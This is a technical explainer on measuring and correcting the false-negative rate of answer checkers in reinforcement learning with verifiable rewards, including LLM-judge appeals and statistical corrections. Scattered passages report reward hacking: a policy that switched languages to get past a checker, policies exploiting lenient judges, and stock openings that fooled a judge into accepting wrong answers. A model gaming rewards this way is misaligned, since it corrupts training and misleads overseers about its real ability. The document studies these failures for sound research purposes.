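# Estimating a reward checker's false-negative rate during reinforcement learning with a language-model judge

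## Why checkers reject correct answers and how the error is counted

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known solution. The model writes an answer, the program compares it with the solution, and training makes accepted answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. The method is cheap because nobody has to grade answers by hand. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) credit the model DeepSeek-R1 with making RLVR popular and find that most open reasoning models are trained with it.

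In mathematics, the checking program's mistakes are mostly rejections of correct answers written in a form its rules do not cover. One remedy is to have a second language model judge a sample of the rejected answers during training and use its verdicts to estimate how often the program is wrong. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed such a scheme in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* and used the estimate to correct the training update.

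### From a group of answers to an update

The language model in training is the policy. For each problem it produces a group of responses, eight in the experiments of Cai and colleagues, and the checker gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. A single reward means little by itself, since a 1 on an easy problem is no achievement. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm, therefore scores each response against the rest of its group:

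Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … rₙ) / (standard deviation of r₁ … rₙ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, n is the number of responses in the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Aᵢ is the advantage, a signed number that sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that response.

In a group of eight responses where the checker accepts two, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each accepted response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each of the six rejected responses gets about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they do in every group. If the checker had accepted all eight responses, or none, every advantage would be zero and the problem would contribute nothing to the update.

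### Two kinds of error

A false negative is a correct response that the checker rejects. In an example from Cai and colleagues, the reference answer to a probability problem is 448/15625. The policy answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal, but the checker scored it 0 because it looked for the fraction. A false positive is a wrong response that the checker accepts. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) found a checker that accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000, because it tolerates relative differences of up to one part in ten thousand.

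Each error has a rate, and the definition of each rate fixes what to divide by:

- The false-negative rate, ρ₁, is the share of truly correct responses that the checker rejects.
- The false-positive rate, ρ₀, is the share of truly wrong responses that the checker accepts.

Many papers report recall instead, the share of correct responses that the checker accepts. Recall is 1 − ρ₁.

### Why rules mostly reject

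A rule-based checker for mathematics first extracts the final answer from the response, usually the last expression inside a LaTeX `\boxed{}` command. It then normalizes the expression, for example by stripping spaces, and compares it with the reference answer as text, as a number or by symbolic algebra. It gives a 1 only if some rule establishes the match. An answer in a form the programmer did not foresee gets a 0, so gaps in the rules cause the checker to reject correct answers far more often than they cause it to accept wrong ones.

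A checker can reject a correct answer at any of these steps. If the policy states its result in a sentence and leaves the box empty, extraction finds nothing. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which changing only the extraction method moved scores on MATH, a standard benchmark, by up to 10 points. Formatting differences can also cause rejections. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs that a widely used checker failed to match, including "18.8°" against "18.8" and "N = n" against "n". Other pairs differ in notation, as when the reference gives the interval (−∞, −5) and the response gives k < −5. Differences in natural-language wording were the most common cause. For example, one reference reads "Any odd number of participants" and the response reads "odd".

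Some equivalent answers look nothing alike, and matching them requires mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a counting problem with the reference C(n,4), the number of ways to choose four things out of n, and a response written as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, which is the same quantity. In another of the paper's examples, the reference is π/4 and the response is 45°. Treating the two as equal is right when the question asks for an angle but would be wrong if 45 were meant as a plain number, and a program that compares only the two answers cannot determine which case applies.

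More elaborate checkers reject fewer correct answers, but they still reject some. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), whose team compared several checkers before training its own models, warns that Hugging Face's open-source Math-Verify library can still fail on non-standard formatting and on problems with several answers. Parsing the reference answer can also cause errors by changing the expression.

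Some disputed cases depend on whether a rounded value counts as correct, which is a matter of convention. Xu and colleagues' list of correct but rejected responses includes 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27%. A stricter convention gives a lower false-negative rate for the same checker and responses, because fewer of the rejected responses count as correct.

### What the audits measured

To measure recall directly, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets, collected 2,000 model responses per set, and had GPT-4o label each response as correct or not. Two people independently labeled 1,000 examples, including some from a set of general-science problems, and their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Huang and colleagues then ran three common checkers on the responses of one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

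On mathematics, recall ranged from 0.95 for the better checkers on the easiest set to 0.78 for the weakest checker on the hardest, so the share of correct answers rejected, ρ₁, ranged from 5% to 22%. The paper's headline figure of 86% average recall is for only the string-matching checker that ships with the training software VERL; the other two averaged about 92% and 93%. On the general-science problems, which include physics and finance, the three checkers' recall was only 0.35, 0.47 and 0.58, so two of them rejected more than half of the correct answers. Precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, stayed at 0.98 or higher throughout.

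Xu and colleagues started with rejected responses. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to generate four responses to each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified, then kept those that had a boxed answer but failed a checker named Prime Verifier. That left about 226,000 responses. They had two language models re-examine each one and counted it as correct only if both labeled it correct. By that test, 87,000 of the rejections, or 38.5%, were wrong.

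A manual inspection of 200 of these 87,000 responses confirmed 199. The inspection covered only responses that both models had passed, so it shows that the count contains few mistakes but not how many correct answers it misses. The count excludes responses on which the two models disagreed and responses with no boxed answer, so the true number of correct answers that the checker rejected is probably higher.

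Xin avoided the need for labels by rewriting each of 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a space or a final period. Xin ran four checker configurations on these rewrites, on rewrites that deliberately change the meaning, and on rewrites whose status depends on what a checker claims to handle, which gave 307,420 verdicts in total. When a checker rejects an equivalent rewrite, the rejection is a false negative by construction, so no judge is needed to identify it.

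The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. Math-Verify accepted 53.8% with one setting and 79.9% with another, and the two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Another checker never rejected a correct rewrite that it processed, but it crashed or timed out on almost 13% of the correct rewrites. A training run that gives a reward of 0 whenever the checker returns no verdict would treat those failures as rejections.

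These figures are useful for comparing checkers, but they are poor predictors of the error rate during training, because Xin counts every rewrite equally while a policy writes some forms constantly and others never. The error with real model outputs can therefore be lower than the audit's figure, although Xin describes that figure as a lower bound because it leaves out the harder mathematical equivalences. For example, if a checker wrongly rejects boxed answers that end with a period, a policy that never writes them that way is unaffected, however many such cases the audit includes.

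### Three denominators

The 38.5% reported by Xu and colleagues and the recall figures from Huang and colleagues seem to conflict because they measure different things. A count of wrongly rejected responses can be divided by all responses, by the rejected responses, or by the correct responses, and only the last gives the false-negative rate. The first three rows below show invented policies of different strength with the same checker, which always rejects 20% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. The last row uses counts from Cai and colleagues.

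| Case | Responses | Truly correct | Accepted | Rejected | Wrongly rejected | Share of all responses | Share of rejections | False-negative rate (share of correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy | 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 840 | 40 | 4.0% | 4.8% | 20% |
| Middling policy | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 600 | 100 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 20% |
| Strong policy | 1,000 | 800 | 640 | 360 | 160 | 16.0% | 44.4% | 20% |
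| Cai and colleagues, approximate | 500 | 312 | 260 | 240 | 52 | 10.4% | 21.7% | 16.7% |

The checker is equally bad in the first three rows, yet the share of rejections that are wrong climbs from under 5% to over 44%. A strong policy makes few real mistakes, so the checker's own errors fill up the pile of rejections. Anyone who re-examines rejected responses, with a judge or by hand, measures this middle quantity, and has to convert it. If a is the share of responses that the checker accepts and w is the share of its rejections that are wrong, and if everything it accepts is correct, then

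ρ₁ = w(1 − a) / (a + w(1 − a))

For the strong policy, w is 0.444 and a is 0.64, which gives 0.16 / 0.80, or 20%.

The same conversion resolves the discrepancy. Four responses to each of some 250,000 problems make about a million responses. If the checker accepted all but the 226,000 it rejected, it accepted about 774,000, and the false-negative rate is 87,000 / (774,000 + 87,000), or roughly 10%. The rate would be higher if many responses had no boxed answer and so were never counted as accepted, but 10% is well within the range that Huang and colleagues found for mathematics.

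Several papers misstate the denominator of the 38% figure. The abstract of Xu and colleagues describes it as a share of all model-generated responses, although the body of the paper gives the right denominator. Cai and colleagues describe the finding correctly in their text, but their opening figure refers to false negatives "reaching 38% rates". Xin cites the 38% as a reported false-negative rate.

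Cai and colleagues ran a rule-based checker on 500 responses to MATH500, a benchmark of 500 problems, and found 52 false negatives and no false positives. They call the 10.4% a "marginal" rate, meaning a share of all responses. Gupta and Joshi repeat it as "10.4% false negatives" without saying what the percentage is of. The last row of the table converts it to a share of correct responses, using the 52.0% accuracy that Cai and colleagues report for the same untrained model on the same benchmark. The conversion is rough because that accuracy is an average over many samples and may not match the accuracy on these 500 responses.

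It is similarly easy to mistake one minus precision for the false-positive rate. If the strong policy's checker had a precision of 0.99, it would accept six or seven wrong responses along with the 640 correct ones. Out of 200 wrong responses, that is a false-positive rate of about 3%, not 1%.

### What a wrong zero costs

In the earlier group of eight, the checker accepted two responses. If one of the six it rejected was also correct, that response gets an advantage of −0.58 instead of the +1.29 it would get with true rewards, and the update makes a correct solution less likely. The error also raises the advantages of the other responses, from +1.29 to +1.73 for the two accepted ones and from −0.77 to −0.58 for the five wrong ones.

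On hard problems, a false negative can remove the entire training signal. If only one response in eight is correct and the checker rejects it, all eight advantages are zero, whereas a correct reward would have given that response an advantage of +2.65. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and had language models re-label its responses. Early in training, the checker found no correct response for 50% of the problems, while the re-labeling found none for only 35%. For about 15% of problems, then, the policy had produced a correct response that did not contribute to the update.

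On easy problems, the reverse happens, and a wrong rejection creates an update where there should be none. If all eight responses are correct but the checker rejects one, that response gets an advantage of −2.65, a strong penalty only for how it was written. Policies do respond to such penalties. Gupta and Joshi describe one that switched to Chinese to get past a checker that rejected English answers.

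### Why one measurement beforehand is not enough

In the audits, ρ₁ varied with both the dataset and the model being checked, so an audit before training is not enough to establish its value during training. The same checker rejected 5% of correct answers on one dataset, 12% on another and more than half on a third. Huang and colleagues also found lower recall on responses from stronger, long-reasoning models than on those from weaker ones, which they attributed to complex problems that only the stronger models solve.

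During training, the policy learns to solve harder problems and also changes how it writes. Suppose a checker rejects 5% of correct answers written as fractions and 40% of those written as decimals. If the policy writes a tenth of its correct answers as decimals, the false-negative rate is 8.5%. If it later writes half of them as decimals, the rate rises to 22.5%, even though the checker hasn't changed.

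There is little direct evidence of such drift. Xu and colleagues report that the share of problems with at least one false negative rose during training to 46.7% for one model and 50.5% for another, but this is a running total, which can only go up. Their stronger evidence is that false negatives made up about 20% of all responses on average during training. The false-negative rate counts only correct responses in its denominator, so it must have been higher than that, and well above the roughly 10% for the dataset as a whole. However, the researchers had selected problems with low measured pass rates, and rejecting correct answers lowers the measured pass rate, so the selection favors problems with false negatives.

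Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of responses, and they consider drift during training still a hypothesis for checkers that rely on a reference answer. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses, at the start and end of training. Measuring continuously is therefore partly a precaution, because error rates differ so much between datasets and models that a rate taken from another study could be several times too high or too low, and nobody knows in advance how far the rate will move during training. Cai and colleagues compute a new estimate at every update and average it with earlier ones, so that it can follow the policy as it changes.

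## Which rejections to appeal, to which judge, and what the verdict is used for

In an appeal, a second model, the judge, reviews a response that the checker rejected and overturns the rejection if it finds the response correct. Before adding appeals to a training run, a practitioner has to establish that the checker makes the kind of error appeals can find, and then decide how to use the verdicts, which judge to use and how many rejections to send. These decisions depend on one another. If verdicts change rewards, the run needs many appeals and a judge that the policy cannot easily fool. If they only help estimate the error rate, a random sample of rejections is enough.

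### Whether appeals suit the checker

Appeals cover only rejections, so they can find false negatives but not false positives. Cai and colleagues explicitly assume that the rule-based checker's false-positive rate is negligible, and they count every accepted response as correct. This assumption is reasonable in the mathematics audits, where at least 98% of accepted responses were correct.

Other checkers err in the opposite direction. A programming problem often comes with a few public tests. A program that fails one of them is wrong, but a program that passes them all may still fail on other inputs. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call this one-sided verifiability. They measured it by comparing several checks with the true labels. These are their figures for responses from the model Qwen3-4B:

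| Benchmark | Check | Rejections that are right | Acceptances that are wrong | Wrong responses that the check rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (code) | Public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | Public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| CodeContests (code) | Public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and constraint checks | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
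| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | A language model looks for errors | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

On TACO the tests catch 88% of the wrong programs, but most of the programs they accept are still wrong because the model writes so few correct ones. In the first four rows every rejection is right by construction, since the checks test only conditions that a correct answer must meet, so any rejection the judge overturned would be a mistake. The last row implies a false-negative rate of about 0.5% and a false-positive rate of 87.5%, so even a perfect estimate of the false-negative rate would leave nearly all of the error uncorrected.

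For such checkers, Xu, He and colleagues do not treat acceptance as evidence that a response is correct. Their method only lowers the probability of rejected responses. It lowers it more when more of the group passed the check, and makes no update when none passed. They also argue that estimating error rates during training may be unreliable here, because the policy learns to satisfy the partial checks and the false-positive rate rises.

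The subject matter alone does not determine which way a checker errs, so it is safer to label a small sample of both accepted and rejected responses before building an appeal stage than to go by the type of checker. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite code-repair tests written by language models that were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference solution. They also cite a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, which would make it a good candidate for appeals.

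### What a verdict changes

A verdict can overturn the reward of the response it concerns, feed an estimate of how often the checker is wrong, or do both.

A successful appeal changes the reward from 0 to 1 before the software computes the advantages, so the wrong rejection doesn't distort the advantages of the response or the rest of its group.

Only the rewards of responses that go to the judge can be corrected. Let q be the appeal probability, the chance that a rejected response is sent to the judge. With q = 0.1 and a perfect judge, a false-negative rate of 20% in the rewards falls only to 18%. Partial appeals can also give identical answers different rewards. If three responses in a group state the same correct answer and the checker rejects all three, there is a 27% chance at the same q that some but not all of them go to the judge. The update then favors one response and penalizes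 another with the same answer. If the judge reads only the final answer, the software can easily avoid this by reusing one verdict for every copy of that answer.

Estimation does not change individual rewards. Instead, the software uses the verdicts to compute the checker's false-negative rate and adjusts the whole update to account for it. This needs far fewer appeals, since a random sample of rejections represents the rest, but the rate does not show which responses the checker wrongly rejected. In the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, an estimated rate of 20% gives every accepted response a weight of +0.2 and every rejected response a weight of −0.8. The wrongly rejected response in the example therefore gets −0.8, the same as the five wrong ones. The correction is meant to be right on average over many responses. If the checker rejects one correct response along with seven wrong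 ones, the correction cannot restore the contrast between them.

The two uses also differ in whether training directly rewards the policy for fooling the judge. If verdicts overturn rewards, a wrong answer that the judge accepts earns a positive advantage, and the policy becomes more likely to produce it again. If verdicts are used only to estimate the false-negative rate, the judge's mistake distorts the estimate, but the wrong answer is rewarded no more than the other rejected responses.

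Appealing only a tenth of rejections weakens that pressure when verdicts do overturn rewards. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a policy did not exploit a faulty reward that appeared only half the time. The protection is less certain on hard problems, where an overturned response may be the only rewarded one in its group and so receive a very large advantage.

Doing both requires no additional appeals, but it creates a risk of correcting the same error twice. The estimate describes the checker alone, whereas the rewards now come from the checker and the judge together. If s is the judge's sensitivity, the share of wrongly rejected responses that it overturns when it sees them, then the false-negative rate left in the rewards is

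ρ₁(1 − qs)

The difference is small when q = 0.1. But if every rejection goes to a perfect judge, no false negatives remain, and a correction based on the checker's original 20% false-negative rate would correct for errors that the appeals had already removed.

Cai and colleagues are inconsistent about what the judge's verdict is used for. In their appendix on prompts, they write that it is "used only to estimate the false negative rate" and that the judge does not replace the rule-based reward. In their appendix on appeal statistics, they write that the same calls "support both reward recovery and online FN-rate estimation", which means that the calls also overturn rewards. The main text mentions only the estimate and the correction. The paper gives an address for its code, and only the code could show which description fits the reported runs.

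How to read the paper's main comparison depends on whether the full method overturns rewards on appeal. One baseline does this without correcting the update. If the full method also overturns rewards, comparing the two isolates the effect of the correction. If it does not, the runs differ in both overturning and correction. In either case, overturning cannot have altered many rewards. With the smallest model, the judge overturned rejections for about 1.9% of all responses in the baseline run and 2.6% in the run with the correction.

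### Choosing the judge

When Cai and colleagues dropped the rules and had the judge grade every answer, the resulting models scored lower on average than models trained with the rule-based checker alone. Using the judge only on answers the checker rejects limits the damage it can do, because it can never take away a reward the checker gave. It also requires fewer judge calls.

Xu and colleagues built TinyV for this position by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 1.5 billion parameters, to answer "True" or "False". Some of the training examples are real rejections from their audit, which larger language models had labeled. For others, a 72-billion-parameter model rewrote answers with different LaTeX, decimal approximations or equivalent expressions, and language models confirmed that the rewritten answers were correct. This produced 638,000 examples, of which the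 team used 159,000, split equally between correct and incorrect answers. They have released the model, data and code.

Because half of its training examples were correct, TinyV may overturn rejections too readily when few of them are wrong, as happens with a weak policy. The correct examples include decimal approximations, so TinyV has also learned to be lenient about rounding, which affects any error rate computed from its verdicts. A team that wants 85.71 to count as wrong when the reference is 600/7 needs a different judge, or at least different training examples.

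The real examples in TinyV's training data all come from one policy and one checker. Cai and colleagues used TinyV behind another checker and with other policies, including a Llama model, so its accuracy in their runs could differ from its accuracy on that data. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported even for its original setting.

#### What the judge sees

TinyV's prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the policy's final answer. The question helps when the two answers alone aren't enough to decide, such as whether 45° is acceptable in place of π/4. With the reference answer, the model only has to compare two expressions instead of solving the problem, which is much more realistic for a model of this size.

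Judging without a reference is much harder. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, caught 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A judge like this would miss false negatives on hard problems, where a correct response is rare and valuable.

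Cai and colleagues list only the problem and the policy's solution as the judge's input, not the reference. If that description is complete, they ran TinyV without information that its training prompt always included, and the verdicts are probably less reliable than they would be with the reference. They may instead have supplied the reference and left it out of the description.

When the reference answer is wrong, a judge that compares responses with it will uphold the checker's rejection of a correct response, so the estimated false-negative rate will leave out that error. Xu and colleagues found three questions with incorrect reference answers while validating their labels with language models.

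TinyV reads only the contents of the final box, which keeps the input short and prevents the policy's reasoning from swaying the verdict. Judges that read more can be misled; Gupta and Joshi report that isolated symbols and stock openings led a 72-billion-parameter judge to accept wrong responses 66.8% of the time on average. The drawback is that TinyV cannot overturn the rejection of a correct answer written outside the box. Some teams will prefer that, since overturning such rejections would remove the policy's incentive to follow the required format.

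#### Whether a larger judge is worth it

Xu and colleagues also trained TinyV-Think, a version that writes an analysis before giving its verdict. Policies trained with either version performed comparably, but training took 53.73 hours with TinyV-Think and 18.71 hours with TinyV. They chose TinyV for their main experiments because it was faster.

The link between accuracy and usefulness in training is similarly weak for xVerify, another specialized verifier. It classifies answers far more accurately than the rule-based Math-Verify library, but Gupta and Joshi report that using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) also found that judges that were more accurate on ordinary answers were not exploited less, and that policies never exploited the smallest of the seven judges it tested, a half-billion-parameter version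 of xVerify.

A second rule-based checker can review rejections instead of a language model. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues used Math-Verify to re-examine answers that their simpler checker had rejected. A rule-based checker is fast, and persuasive wording doesn't affect its verdict. But it recovers only answers that its own rules cover, so the estimated false-negative rate leaves out correct answers that both checkers reject, such as many written in words. This method suits a checker with simple parsing failures better than one that receives answers in natural language.

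### How many rejections to send

Published systems range from sending every rejection to sending a random tenth:

| System | Rejections sent | Second checker | What the verdict changes | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyV, Xu and colleagues | All with a boxed answer | TinyV | The response's reward | 6% more time per training step |
| Hybrid verifier, Huang and colleagues | All | A language model | The response's reward | 25.7% more training time |
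| Appeals baseline, Cai and colleagues | A random tenth | TinyV | The response's reward | 7,963 judge calls |
| Appeals with forward correction, Cai and colleagues | A random tenth | TinyV | The estimated rate, and possibly the reward | 8,255 judge calls |

The hybrid verifier's overhead, as reported by Gupta and Joshi, is about four times TinyV's, although the two percentages come from different training setups and measure slightly different things. TinyV adds little overhead because it is small, reads a short input and outputs a single word.

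Sending TinyV only a sample of the rejections saves little time. If judging time is proportional to the number of appeals, sending a tenth of them cuts the overhead from 6% to 0.6%, which saves about 5% of a training step. But nine out of ten wrongly rejected responses then have no chance of being corrected. A team that wants to overturn rewards and is willing to trust TinyV's verdicts is better off sending every rejection.

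Sampling matters more when the judge is slow. TinyV-Think added about 35 hours to a training run compared with TinyV. If judging time is again assumed to be proportional to the number of rejections judged, sending it a tenth of them would add only about three and a half hours. Sampling therefore makes a slower and possibly more careful judge practical, provided that its verdicts are used for estimation. Sampling also makes sense when the team fears that the policy will learn to exploit the judge and wants to keep its verdicts out of the rewards.

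The number of calls to the judge depends on q and on how many responses the checker rejects, so it falls as the policy improves. Cai and colleagues sample eight responses to each of 128 problems per update, or 1,024 in total. If the checker rejects half of them, q = 0.1 means about 51 calls per update. They report that appeals covered 8.1% of all responses in the baseline run and 9.3% in the run with the correction. At q = 0.1, the checker must have rejected about 81% of responses in the first run and 93% in the second.

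Those figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The run with more rejections produced the better model. Dividing the number of calls by the appeal rate gives about 98,000 responses for the baseline and 89,000 for the corrected run, although both should have processed the same data. The call counts still show that the judge's workload was modest, but they are a weak basis for predicting the workload in another run.

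Which rejections to appeal also depends on what the verdict is used for. A team that only wants to repair rewards can choose freely, and might start with groups in which the checker accepted nothing, since overturning a single rejection there can restore a training signal. That selection would make an estimate misleading, because rejections in those groups may be wrong more or less often than others. Cai and colleagues avoid this by giving every rejection the same chance of appeal. Responses cut off before a final answer can skip the judge in either case, as long as the estimate still counts them as rejections that the judge would have upheld.

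## Correcting the estimate for the judge's own mistakes

To estimate the false-negative rate, Cai and colleagues count the rejections that the judge overturns and divide by the appeal probability q, which scales the count up to all rejections. They then divide this estimated number of false negatives by the sum of itself and the number of accepted responses. The calculation treats every overturned rejection as a correct response and every upheld one as a wrong response, but the judge sometimes overturns rejections of wrong responses and upholds rejections of correct ones. When the policy gets most problems wrong, nearly all rejections are right. If the judge mistakenly overturns even a modest share of them, it can add more false negatives to the count than the checker made.

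### How the judge's errors enter the overturn rate

Let π be the share of rejected responses that are in fact correct (w in the earlier conversion formula). The judge overturns a share s of these wrongly rejected responses, as it should. It also overturns a share f of the rightly rejected ones, by mistake. The overturn rate m is therefore

m = πs + (1 − π)f

and solving for π gives

π = (m − f) / (s − f)

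Rogan and Gladen worked out this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. Putting π into the earlier formula gives the false-negative rate. The correction requires the judge to do better than chance, meaning s is larger than f. Apart from sampling error, m then lies between f and s. If sampling error pushes m below f, the correction gives a negative π, which is usually replaced with zero.

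Suppose the checker rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts no wrong ones, and the judge has s = 0.85 and f = 0.15. The table shows how the judge would classify every rejection among 1,000 responses, for policies of different strength.

| Correct responses | Accepted | Wrongly rejected | Rightly rejected | Overturned correctly | Overturned by mistake | Overturn rate | Uncorrected estimate of ρ₁ |
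|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 20 | 800 | 17 | 120 | 16.7% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 500 | 42.5 | 75 | 21.4% | 0.21 |
| 80% | 720 | 80 | 200 | 68 | 30 | 35.0% | 0.12 |

The true rate is 0.10 in every row. The uncorrected estimate starts at more than four times that value and falls as the policy improves, although neither the checker nor the judge has changed. A team that plotted this estimate during training could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the policy was learning to write answers the checker can parse. The two kinds of judge error cancel only when about 91% of responses are correct, and above that share the estimate is slightly too low.

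The correction recovers 0.10 in all three rows when s and f are exact, but it can fail badly when they are slightly wrong. In the first row, m is 0.167 and f is 0.15, so the estimate depends on a difference of 0.017. If the team believes f is 0.13, the corrected estimate is 0.19, still nearly twice the true value. If it believes f is 0.17, the corrected estimate is negative.

Errors in s matter much less than errors in f. Taking s as 0.75 instead of 0.85 moves the first-row estimate only to 0.11. The mistake about f also has little effect once the policy is strong. In the last row, using 0.13 for f gives an estimate of 0.11. So the correction is least reliable for weak policies and hard problems, which is also where the uncorrected estimate is furthest off.

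### How often judges err on ordinary answers

Cai and colleagues report that the checker made 52 false negatives and no false positives on 500 MATH500 items. They also report that a language-model verifier made 81 false negatives and 168 false positives with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy.

They do not combine the two sets of counts, but doing so shows what appeals would have produced. This assumes that both sets describe the same 500 responses, that every rejection goes to the judge and that the judge gives the same verdicts again. Since the checker accepted no wrong responses, it must have rejected all 168 wrong responses that the judge accepted. The judge would overturn those 168 correct rejections and at most 52 mistaken ones. At least 76% of its overturns (168 out of at most 220) would therefore be mistakes.

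The counts also set a minimum for f. The judge wrongly rejected 81 correct responses, so at most 419 of the 500 were wrong, and f was at least 168/419, or 40%. It may have been much higher. The rough estimate derived earlier from the policy's accuracy was 312 correct responses, which would make f 168/188, or 89%. The judge would then have done worse than chance, because it would have accepted only 74% of the correct responses. Its verdicts beat chance only if between 161 and 252 of the responses were correct.

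The judge's mistakes can be crude. In one of the 168 false positives, the problem asked for the alternating sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to 100. The policy copied the problem incorrectly and then printed an empty answer box repeatedly, and the judge accepted the response. A rule that upholds the checker's rejection of every empty answer would prevent this kind of error without calling the judge.

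The training statistics support the same conclusion. In the run with appeals and forward correction, Cai and colleagues report that 9.3% of responses went to the judge, which overturned 27.45% of those rejections. They do not report the false-negative rate that the software computed from these verdicts. If q was 0.1, their default, the checker rejected 93% of responses and accepted only 7%. Scaled up to all rejections, the overturns come to 0.093 × 0.2745 / 0.1, or 25.5% of all responses, and the estimated false-negative rate is 0.255 / (0.255 + 0.07), or about 0.78. The same arithmetic gives about 0.49 for the baseline run with appeals but no forward correction. Both figures are rough because they use averages over a whole run, whereas the software makes a new estimate at every update.

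A checker that rejected nearly four out of five correct answers would be far worse than any that the mathematics audits found. Judge error explains the figure more easily. With a true false-negative rate of 10%, s = 0.85 and 7% of responses accepted, an f of 0.27 is enough to produce the observed overturn rate. Alternatively, q may not have been 0.1 throughout, which the odd appeal counts discussed earlier make plausible. If the checker rejected half of all responses, the same overturn rate would give an estimate of 0.22.

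The two sets of figures are also hard to reconcile. If the judge's f were at least 40%, an overturn rate of 27% would require a sensitivity below 27%. The judge probably made false acceptances less often on the training responses than on the MATH500 items, perhaps because the policies or the inputs differed. A value of f from one setting is therefore a poor basis for correcting an estimate in another.

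Gupta and Joshi report that when verifiers disagreed about a response, it was usually wrong, which suggests that judges accept too many wrong responses. Every overturned rejection is such a disagreement between the checker and the judge. They also report that general language models used as verifiers lose about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lose about 8.

Some verifiers err in the opposite direction. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) measured three reward models, which are language models trained to score responses, after converting their scores to accept or reject. The last column below uses the fact that the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate grows as 1/(s − f)², a result that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) credits to Lang and Reiczigel. Dividing by a small s − f magnifies random fluctuations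 in the overturn rate.

| Reward model | Task | Wrong responses accepted (f) | Correct responses accepted (s) | s − f | Variance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | Mathematics | 2.0% | 60.8% | 0.59 | 2.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | Mathematics | 21.6% | 67.6% | 0.46 | 4.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Code | 53.0% | 76.7% | 0.24 | 17.8 |

AceMath-7B-RM misses almost two fifths of correct responses, but it would be a better judge for estimation than the one in the worked example. With its error rates, the uncorrected estimates for the three policies would be 0.14, 0.08 and 0.07. These are much closer to the true rate of 0.10 than the worked example's estimate of 0.43, and they vary far less between policies. Unless almost all responses are correct, a team that wants to estimate the false-negative rate should prefer a judge that rarely overturns correct rejections, even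 if it misses many real false negatives. But AceMath-7B-RM's error rates were measured using artificially altered wrong answers, and a policy's own wrong answers may be harder to detect.

### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers have long had to evaluate a cheap test when only some patients, the verified ones, also receive the definitive test. If the cheap test's result affects who gets verified, error rates calculated from the verified patients alone are misleading. This problem is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes developed an early correction for it. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the correction first calculates the share of verified patients who have the disease, separately for those who tested positive and negative on the cheap test. It then applies each share to the unverified patients with the same result.

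The same steps work for a checker. Suppose it accepts 600 of 1,000 responses and rejects 400. People label 60 of the accepted responses and find 57 correct, and they label 100 of the rejected responses and find 20 correct. Scaling each group up to its full size gives 570 correct responses among the acceptances and 80 among the rejections, so the false-negative rate is 80/650, or 12%. Without scaling, the estimate would be 20/77, or 26%, which is too high because people labelled a quarter of the rejections but only a tenth of the acceptances.

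Cai and colleagues do this scaling for the rejections by dividing by q. For the acceptances, they assume that all of the responses are correct. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* also states that the shares are unbiased when nothing but the first test's result influences who gets verified. Random appeals meet this condition, but appeals chosen from groups with no accepted response do not.

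#### Retesting only one kind of result

Discrepant analysis, a disputed method, is a closer parallel to appeals. Laboratories used it in the 1990s to evaluate DNA-amplification tests for infections. They compared the new test with an established method, usually growing the organism in culture, and ran a third test only when the two disagreed.

The method had a reasonable motive, because culture misses some real infections and a comparison with culture alone therefore counts some of the new test's correct positives as errors. Its defenders claimed that its estimates of specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, were typically less biased than those based on culture and had little appreciable bias. Hadgu disputed both claims in *Discrepant analysis* (1999) and, in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method* (2000), endorsed a worked example by a colleague,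 McAdam, in which the method raised the new test's apparent accuracy markedly and without justification.

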